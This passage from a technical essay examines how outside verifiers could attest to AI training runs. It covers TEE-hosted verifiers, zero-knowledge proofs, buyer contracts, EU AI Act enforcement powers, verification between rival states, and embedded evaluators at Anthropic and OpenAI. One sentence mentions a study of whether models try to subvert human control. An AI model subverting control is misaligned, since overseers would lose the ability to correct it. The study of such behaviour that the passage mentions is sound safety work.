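The main drawback for the developer is that a second firm sees its secrets. One way to limit this is to give each firm a different part of the evidence, such as the hardware reports or the dataset records, and have a lead verifier combine their results. An IETF design for multiple verifiers works this way. Most of the firms then learn less, but only one firm appraises each part, so the arrangement doesn't offer the protection of a second opinion.

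### Running the verifier inside a TEE

SLSA prefers to place trust in code rather than in individuals, because people can analyse code, whereas individuals make mistakes, lose control of their credentials and sometimes act maliciously. The audit firm could apply this principle by publishing its appraisal software and running it in a TEE. Birkholz and colleagues describe the general method, in which the verifier first acts as an attester and proves its own state to the relying party. For the audit firm, the steps might be:

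1. The firm publishes its software, so anyone can rebuild it and calculate the expected measurement.
2. The software starts in a confidential virtual machine and creates a signing key there.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the software's measurement and a digest of the public key.
4. The developer checks this report and sends its evidence over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
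5. The software appraises the evidence and signs the summary.
6. Customers check both the processor's report and the signature on the summary.

If the TEE is secure, the firm's staff can neither read the evidence nor sign a verdict that the published software didn't produce. This protects both the developer and the customer. Since the software is public, the firm can safely show its own hardware report before the developer reveals anything.

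Some of the summary would still depend on people outside the TEE. Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no clock of their own, so the host could supply a false verification time. The policy and reference values also come from outside, and the summary should include their digests so customers can tell which ones the software used.

#### Identifying the code that made the check

TrustMee provides part of this design. A verifier normally needs a separate code module for each kind of hardware. Trustee, for example, has 11, and a flaw in one could let an attacker corrupt Trustee's verdicts on every kind. TrustMee moves this code into small programs outside the verifier. The machine being verified sends its evidence and identifies the program that can check it.

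TrustMee lets the developer supply the program that checks the developer's own evidence. To make this safe, it runs the program in a sandbox, where it cannot reach the verifier's signing key, and puts the program's digest in the signed result. The verifier's policy lists the programs it accepts for each kind of hardware. A relying party can also use the digest to reject results from programs it doesn't trust. A VSA could include the digest in its optional field for the verifier's tools.

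Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built programs for AMD and Intel processors but not for NVIDIA GPUs. Checking AMD evidence took 3.67 times as long as in ordinary Trustee. Moving the cryptography out of the sandbox cut the delay to less than 3 milliseconds per request. An extra 3 milliseconds for each of the 3.3 million reports would add less than three hours in total.

TrustMee still requires trust in the verifier, because its security analysis assumes that attackers cannot compromise the verifier. The researchers suggest running the verifier in a confidential virtual machine to keep a checking program secret from the host, but leave this to future work. TrustMee also cannot detect a mistake in an approved program. If several audit firms used the same program, they would all repeat its mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that a result is correct.

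#### Who verifies the verifier?

The customer now has to check hardware evidence about the verifier. If another verifier checks it for them, the customer needs a reason to trust that verifier too. This regress ends only when the customer checks a report directly against a chip maker's key. That is much easier than checking the training run, because the customer checks one report about public software instead of 3.3 million reports about secret software.

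The customer still has to trust the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the verifier's server. An audit firm that owned the server could attack it with the same cheap equipment a developer could use on its own training cluster, so the firm should run its software on a machine owned by someone with no interest in the verdict. It could also choose a processor from a different maker than the training cluster's, so that a single flaw would be less likely to compromise both.

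### Replacing the verdict with a proof

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer might use one to prove either of the following:

- It has hardware reports that match a published digest and satisfy edition 4 of the policy.
- The declared training procedure, applied to data with the declared digests, produces this checkpoint.

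#### Proving that the evidence passes

With a proof of the first statement, customers would no longer have to rely on the audit firm's honesty, signing key or ability to keep secrets. The developer could produce the proof itself, and customers' software could check it.

Someone would still have to translate the policy into a precise mathematical statement. If the translation accepted an empty list of GPUs, the developer could produce a valid proof for a run with no GPU reports. Customers would need experts to review the translation, but the review could be public because the translation contains no secrets.

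This kind of proof does not protect against forged hardware evidence. A report signed with a stolen chip key has a valid signature, and the proof establishes only that the signature is valid. The customer would still depend on guards and inspections at the data centre.

The computing time may be manageable. If proving that one report passed took one second, proving it for all 3.3 million reports would take one machine 38 days, or 512 machines less than two hours.

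#### Proving the training itself

A proof of the second statement would not need hardware evidence. If the proof system was sound, even a developer with full control of its chips could not prove a false result. But the proof would not show that the data were lawful or that the developer had trained no other models.

The main obstacle is that generating a proof has typically required hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as the original work. If it took a thousand times as much, a proof of the 60-day run would occupy the whole cluster for about 164 years. To finish within a year, the developer would need a method that took only about six times as much computation as the training.

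Proof systems also work most naturally with whole numbers, whereas training uses floating-point arithmetic. The developer would have to either reproduce floating-point rounding in the proof, which takes extra computation, or train the model differently.

Proving only a random sample of the training steps would take less computation. If each step used 16 million tokens, the run would have about 940,000 steps of 5.5 seconds each. If proving a step took a thousand times as much work as running it, the cluster would need about six days to produce 100 proofs. These would almost certainly expose a developer that had falsified 5% of the steps, but would probably miss one that had falsified only 50 steps. For now, zero-knowledge proofs seem more realistic for the appraisal than for the training.

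### Which remedy answers which failure

The table assumes that customers insist on each remedy and reject summaries that lack it. A dash means the remedy helps little or not at all.

| Remedy | Dishonest firm | Software error | Stolen key | Contradictory verdicts | Leaked secrets | Forged hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choice and payment | Reduces | – | – | – | – | – |
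| Later audits | Detects some | Detects some | – | – | Adds risk | – |
| Tests of every rejection | – | Reduces | – | – | – | – |
| Public log | – | – | Detects | Detects | – | – |
| Second verifier | Reduces | Reduces, except for shared causes | Reduces | Reduces | Adds risk | – |
| Published software in a TEE | Prevents, if the TEE holds | Makes review possible | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | – |
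| Proof that the evidence passes | Prevents | Makes review possible | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | – |
| Proof of the training | Prevents | Makes review possible | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Makes the evidence unnecessary, at very high cost |

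## Whether customers and regulators can rely on a summary

Relying on a claim means acting on it without checking whether it is true. Suppose a bank installs the 70-billion-parameter model because the audit firm's summary has the result PASSED. Even if the bank's software runs all seven checks, the bank is still relying on the firm, because those checks show who signed the verdict but not whether it is true.

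Reliance can be reasonable without certainty. For a customer, it makes sense when

*p* × (*L* − *R*) < *C*

where *p* is the chance that the verdict is false, *L* is the loss if it is, *R* is the part of the loss that someone else would repay, and *C* is the extra cost of the best alternative, such as a model whose developer shows its evidence. Suppose the bank would lose €5 million if the model turned out to contain stolen emails, the contract would repay €1 million, and the next-best model costs €200,000 more. The two sides are equal when *p* is 5%. The bank doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*, only good reason to think that it is well below 5%.

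A regulator cannot use the same test, because much of the harm from a false pass would fall on people who signed no contract and would receive no compensation. Whether the regulator re-examines passes also affects how developers behave, since a developer has more to gain from a false pass if it knows nobody will ever re-examine it.

### A purchase

The bank will run the weights on its own servers. Its contract with the developer should fix in advance every value that its software has to compare:

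- the audit firm's identifier and public key
- the digest of edition 4 of the training policy
- the expected resource URI and the values required under verifiedLevels
- the maximum age of a summary and the address of the revocation list

SLSA suggests that a buyer can require a vendor to implement SLSA as a contract term, or to be certified by a trusted third-party auditor. Those terms concern the vendor's general practices, and the bank also needs terms about one particular training run.

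When an engineer tries to install a release, the bank's deployment software hashes the files, checks the summary against the contract's values, and blocks the model from loading if anything differs. It keeps checking the summary's age and the revocation list while the model is in use. The contract should specify what happens if the summary lapses, since a bank can't switch off a fraud-detection system because the audit firm was a day late. A two-week grace period might be reasonable for a lapse, but not for a withdrawal.

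The contract also has to say who pays for a false pass. The developer should guarantee the facts about the training, not just that it holds a passing summary. Otherwise, a developer that deceived the audit firm would have kept its promise. The firm's contract is probably with the developer, and in many legal systems an auditor owes little to outsiders. The bank should therefore get the firm's written agreement that it may rely on the summary. Even then, the firm would normally pay only for careless work. If the developer forged hardware reports that no careful firm would have caught, the bank could make a claim only under the developer's guarantee.

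Any such claim would be hard to win, because the bank would have to show that the pass was false without seeing the confidential evidence. The contract can let an independent expert, bound to confidentiality, examine the evidence after a serious allegation. The developer would have 30 days to produce records that match the digest in the summary. If it failed to, the pass would be treated as false under the contract, which also gives the developer a strong reason to keep its records.

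### What an auditor's report includes

Companies already rely on auditors for facts about their suppliers that they can't check themselves. For a SOC 2 report, a common example, an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, following standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

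| | SOC 2 Type 2 report | Training summary |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A supplier's controls over a period | One set of files |
| Description of the system | Included | None |
| Tests and their results | Listed for each control | None |
| Exceptions | Listed, even if the overall opinion is favourable | No standard field |
| Verdict | An opinion, which the auditor can qualify | PASSED or FAILED |
| What the customer must do itself | Listed where the controls depend on it | None |
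| Link to a particular file | None | Digest |
| Checking by software | Impractical | Designed for it |

The list of exceptions is probably the most useful part for a customer. If an auditor samples 25 people who left the supplier and finds that two kept their passwords a week too long, the auditor may still give a favourable opinion, and the customer can decide whether those two cases matter. With a verification summary, if the audit firm found 400 hardware reports missing from the training run and judged the gap harmless under its policy, the customer would see only PASSED.

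Suppliers usually show SOC 2 reports under a confidentiality agreement. The AICPA also defines a SOC 3 report, a shorter public version that leaves out the detailed tests. A VSA is closer to SOC 3, and the audit firm could likewise publish the VSA and give customers a confidential report on what it tested, how many reports were missing and how it resolved odd results. The confidential report need not include the dataset digests or the training code. The firm could put this report's digest in an added field of the VSA, so that it couldn't later give out a different version.

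### Customers who use the model through an API

A customer who sends prompts to the developer's servers through an API, an interface for other companies' software, has no files to hash. The summary shows that some checkpoint passed, but the customer also needs evidence that the machine answering its prompts has loaded that checkpoint. The developer could supply this with the same hardware features that record a training run:

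1. A small public serving program starts in a confidential virtual machine, hashes the weight files as it loads them, and creates a key pair.
2. The customer sends a nonce.
3. The program hashes its public key together with the digests of the weight files. It puts the resulting 32 bytes and a 32-byte nonce in the report-data field.
4. The processor and the GPUs sign their reports.
5. The customer, or a service it trusts, appraises the reports and compares the weight digests with the subject of the summary.
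6. The customer encrypts its prompts so that only the holder of the private key, inside that virtual machine, can read them.

The customer needs to do this only once per connection, and the encryption stops the developer from secretly sending the prompts to a different machine. *PAL*M* has already produced comparable evidence for chat sessions on one server.

If the developer serves the model at a lower numerical precision, the audit firm needs evidence that approved software converted it, and has to add the converted files to the summary's subject. The developer can also change the model's answers without changing the checkpoint, by adding hidden instructions, filters or a small set of extra weights. If the customer cares about these additions, the serving program should record them too. The developer also owns the serving machines, so it could attack them physically, as it could the training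 cluster.

A cheaper option is for the developer to sign each response together with the checkpoint's digest. The signature does not prove what the server ran, but a customer who later discovers that the developer used a different checkpoint would have a signed false statement as evidence. That may be enough for a customer with little at stake.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, when a company places them on the EU market. It applies regardless of where the company has its headquarters. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

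| Part of the Act | What the Commission can do | Use in the training case |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Request technical documentation | Covers the parameter count, the origin of the data and the computation used |
| Article 91 | Request that documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance | Could reach hardware reports, if they exist |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through APIs or other technical means, including source code | Lets officials test the model and read its code |
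| Article 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Makes refusals and false answers costly |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of enforcement. The Commission can then conduct an evaluation if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* (text as amended to 27 July 2026) confirms that independent experts can carry out the evaluation, so the Commission could itself hire a firm much like the one in the training case.

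The Commission's procedural rules may matter as much as the Act. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that under the draft, access could include the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Officials with the weights could compute their digests and check them against a summary. However, the machines that host a finished model may not be the ones that trained it.

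The obligations on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, but this grace period doesn't cover models released in 2026.

#### The 10²⁵ threshold

Under Article 51, a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and so to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission and meet extra duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

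The audit firm's value AUDITOR_RECORDED_COMPUTE_BELOW_1E25 doesn't settle whether those duties apply. It covers only the recorded chain, whereas the Act refers to cumulative computation, and the Act's recitals include activities such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Commission could accept the summary as support for the recorded part of the total, but would have to ask about the rest. It can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

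#### A right to evidence that may not exist

The Act does not require developers to train on confidential GPUs or to keep chip reports. If the developer never collected the 3.3 million reports, the Commission can demand other records and can fine the developer if its documentation is incomplete, but nobody can recreate the reports. An arrangement with an audit firm, made before training starts, would produce evidence that the Commission could request later. That evidence may be the summary's most valuable benefit to a regulator, even one that never accepts the summary's verdict.

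### Using summaries to choose what to open

A regulator that can open the evidence may have little use for another party's verdict, because it can apply its own policy and avoid depending on a firm that the developer may have chosen and paid. A passing verdict could even do harm if busy officials took it as a reason not to examine the evidence.

Nobody can open every report. If 40 models each came with 3.3 million reports, the AI Office would have about 133 million. Suppose it can examine eight models a quarter. It could choose five with a failed summary, no summary or a credible complaint, and pick the other three at random from the 35 that passed. Without the random selection, a developer with a dishonest verifier would face the least scrutiny. A model with a false pass would have an 8.6% chance of being picked each quarter, or about 30% over a year if the Office drew a fresh sample each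 time.

A summary also helps officials follow the Act's confidentiality rules. Under Article 78, they must protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that are strictly necessary, and delete the data once they no longer need them. An official who has the policy and a description of the evidence can make a narrow request, such as one report from each of the 512 servers in the second week of training. The Office can use the digest in the summary to check whether the developer supplied the original reports, even after deleting its copy and requesting them again.

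These benefits depend on using the summary as an index to the evidence, and they disappear if a passing result exempts a model from review.

### Where no such power exists

A developer that never offers its model in the EU is largely beyond these powers, and a regulator outside the EU may have no right to any evidence. Such a regulator can still bar government departments from buying a model without a summary from a verifier it recognises, but this works only if the developer wants to sell to them. The summary may be the only evidence the regulator gets, and it may come from a verifier in the developer's own country, whose government could put pressure on the verifier.

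The problem is hardest between rival states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls that he called in an earlier essay for the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety. If two rival states agreed to keep training runs below some limit, each would want proof that the other had complied, but neither would hand over its training records.

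Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency studied how inspectors could confirm that a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium without learning the design of the weapon part inside. They developed an "information barrier", a measuring device that took detailed readings but showed the inspector only whether the contents met agreed conditions. The owner had to be sure the device leaked nothing, and the inspector had to be sure the owner hadn't rigged it. The partners built prototypes but never put the system into use.

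A verifier for AI training would have to satisfy both states in the same way:

1. Both states approve the policy, and both can inspect and rebuild the appraisal software.
2. They obtain several identical servers for the verifier. One state chooses at random which server to use, and the other takes one of the remaining servers apart.
3. A summary counts only if it has signatures from keys held by both states.
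4. Inspectors from both states guard the training cluster and the verifier's server throughout the run.
5. Each state keeps a copy of every digest, and the evidence stays sealed at a site that neither can open alone.
6. If either state withholds its signature past a deadline, an agreed inspection follows.

The last rule matters because a state could otherwise block every unfavourable verdict by refusing to sign.

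Even this verifier would have a weak point, because evidence from confidential GPUs depends on the keys of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which are all American companies. Chinese officials could reasonably worry that the US government might compel one of these companies to help forge a report, and American officials would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Taking a server apart would not reveal that a key had been copied. Hardware evidence could reduce the number of inspectors each state needs but not replace them, and it would not cover clusters that a state hadn't declared.

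### People inside the developer

Some AI companies now let outside assessors see confidential evidence in person. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

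The main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within set categories and decides what falls into them.

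OpenAI followed in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors, with access that varies by assignment. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

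| Assessor | Access | What the developer can keep out | What the assessor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools, at a level similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Material in set categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Its findings, and whether they depend on redacted material |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Two reports, and how redactions affect them |
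| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | A report on released models, and which access requests OpenAI refused |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with authority over the company will see any findings withheld from the public.

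#### A verdict without most of its evidence

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's first results under these terms. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which leaves readers in much the same position as a customer with a VSA.

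Readers of METR's reviews do have two advantages over that customer. METR lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It can also express doubt, which a verdict of PASSED or FAILED would not convey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it considered was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The audit firm could adopt the first practice by publishing a short statement of what it withheld and whether its verdict depended on it.

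*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that verdicts are the wrong goal for now because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own views. Openness also lets readers judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

The objection to vague claims is weaker for a training summary, because whether a run read a dataset with a certain digest is a precise question. Two competent firms with the same evidence should give the same answer. By contrast, METR notes that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Cotra's point about judging evaluators still applies in full, because a customer who sees only passes can't tell a careful firm from a careless one.

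Embedded assessors and hardware evidence could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An assessor in the building can watch the servers, question staff about undeclared runs and look at the company's internal accounts of its computing, but depends on what the company chooses to show. A digest fixed during training would let the assessor test whether the records the company shows are the originals.

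Amodei wants legislation to include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, risk assessments, and limits on the pace of development. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. The legislation Amodei wants could settle who appoints and pays the audit firm, which the VSA format leaves open.

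### Official acceptance

SLSA advises producers of closed-source software to consider VSAs when their main aim is to build trust or to comply with audits and legal requirements. But version 1.2 has no track for model training, so a regulator, standard or contract that accepted a VSA for training would itself have to specify the policy, the acceptable verifiers and the meaning of each custom value.

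The AI Act does not mention VSAs, so a summary has no special status under it. A summary could gain such status if an approved code of practice or a European harmonised standard recognised it. Developers can use an approved code to demonstrate compliance, and complying with a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that they have met the obligations the standard covers. A developer that follows neither must show other adequate means of compliance. It could include a summary in its case, but the Commission would be free to disregard it.

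Private contracts need no such recognition. A bank and a developer can already agree to accept a training summary, though outsiders might never know because contracts are usually confidential. Until a standard exists, a developer should assume that only those who have agreed in writing to accept a summary will do so.

| Party | What it needs | What the summary supplies | What someone must add |
|---|---|---|---|
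| Customer with the weights | Assurance that these files came from the declared run | A signed verdict tied to the files | Contract terms, a right to have an expert open the evidence, and a report of exceptions |
| Customer using an API | The same assurance about the model that answers its prompts | A verdict on a checkpoint it can't see | Hardware evidence from the serving machine |
| Regulator with powers like the Commission's | Accurate information and a way to choose what to examine | A guide to the evidence and a digest to check it against | Rules on keeping evidence, random reviews, and an account of computation outside the run |
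| Regulator without such powers | Some evidence from a developer that owes it none | Possibly the only evidence it will get | A condition on sales, and a verifier free from pressure by the developer's government |
| States checking each other | Proof of compliance without an exchange of secrets | A verdict that reveals little | A jointly controlled verifier, inspectors at the cluster, and a search for undeclared sites |
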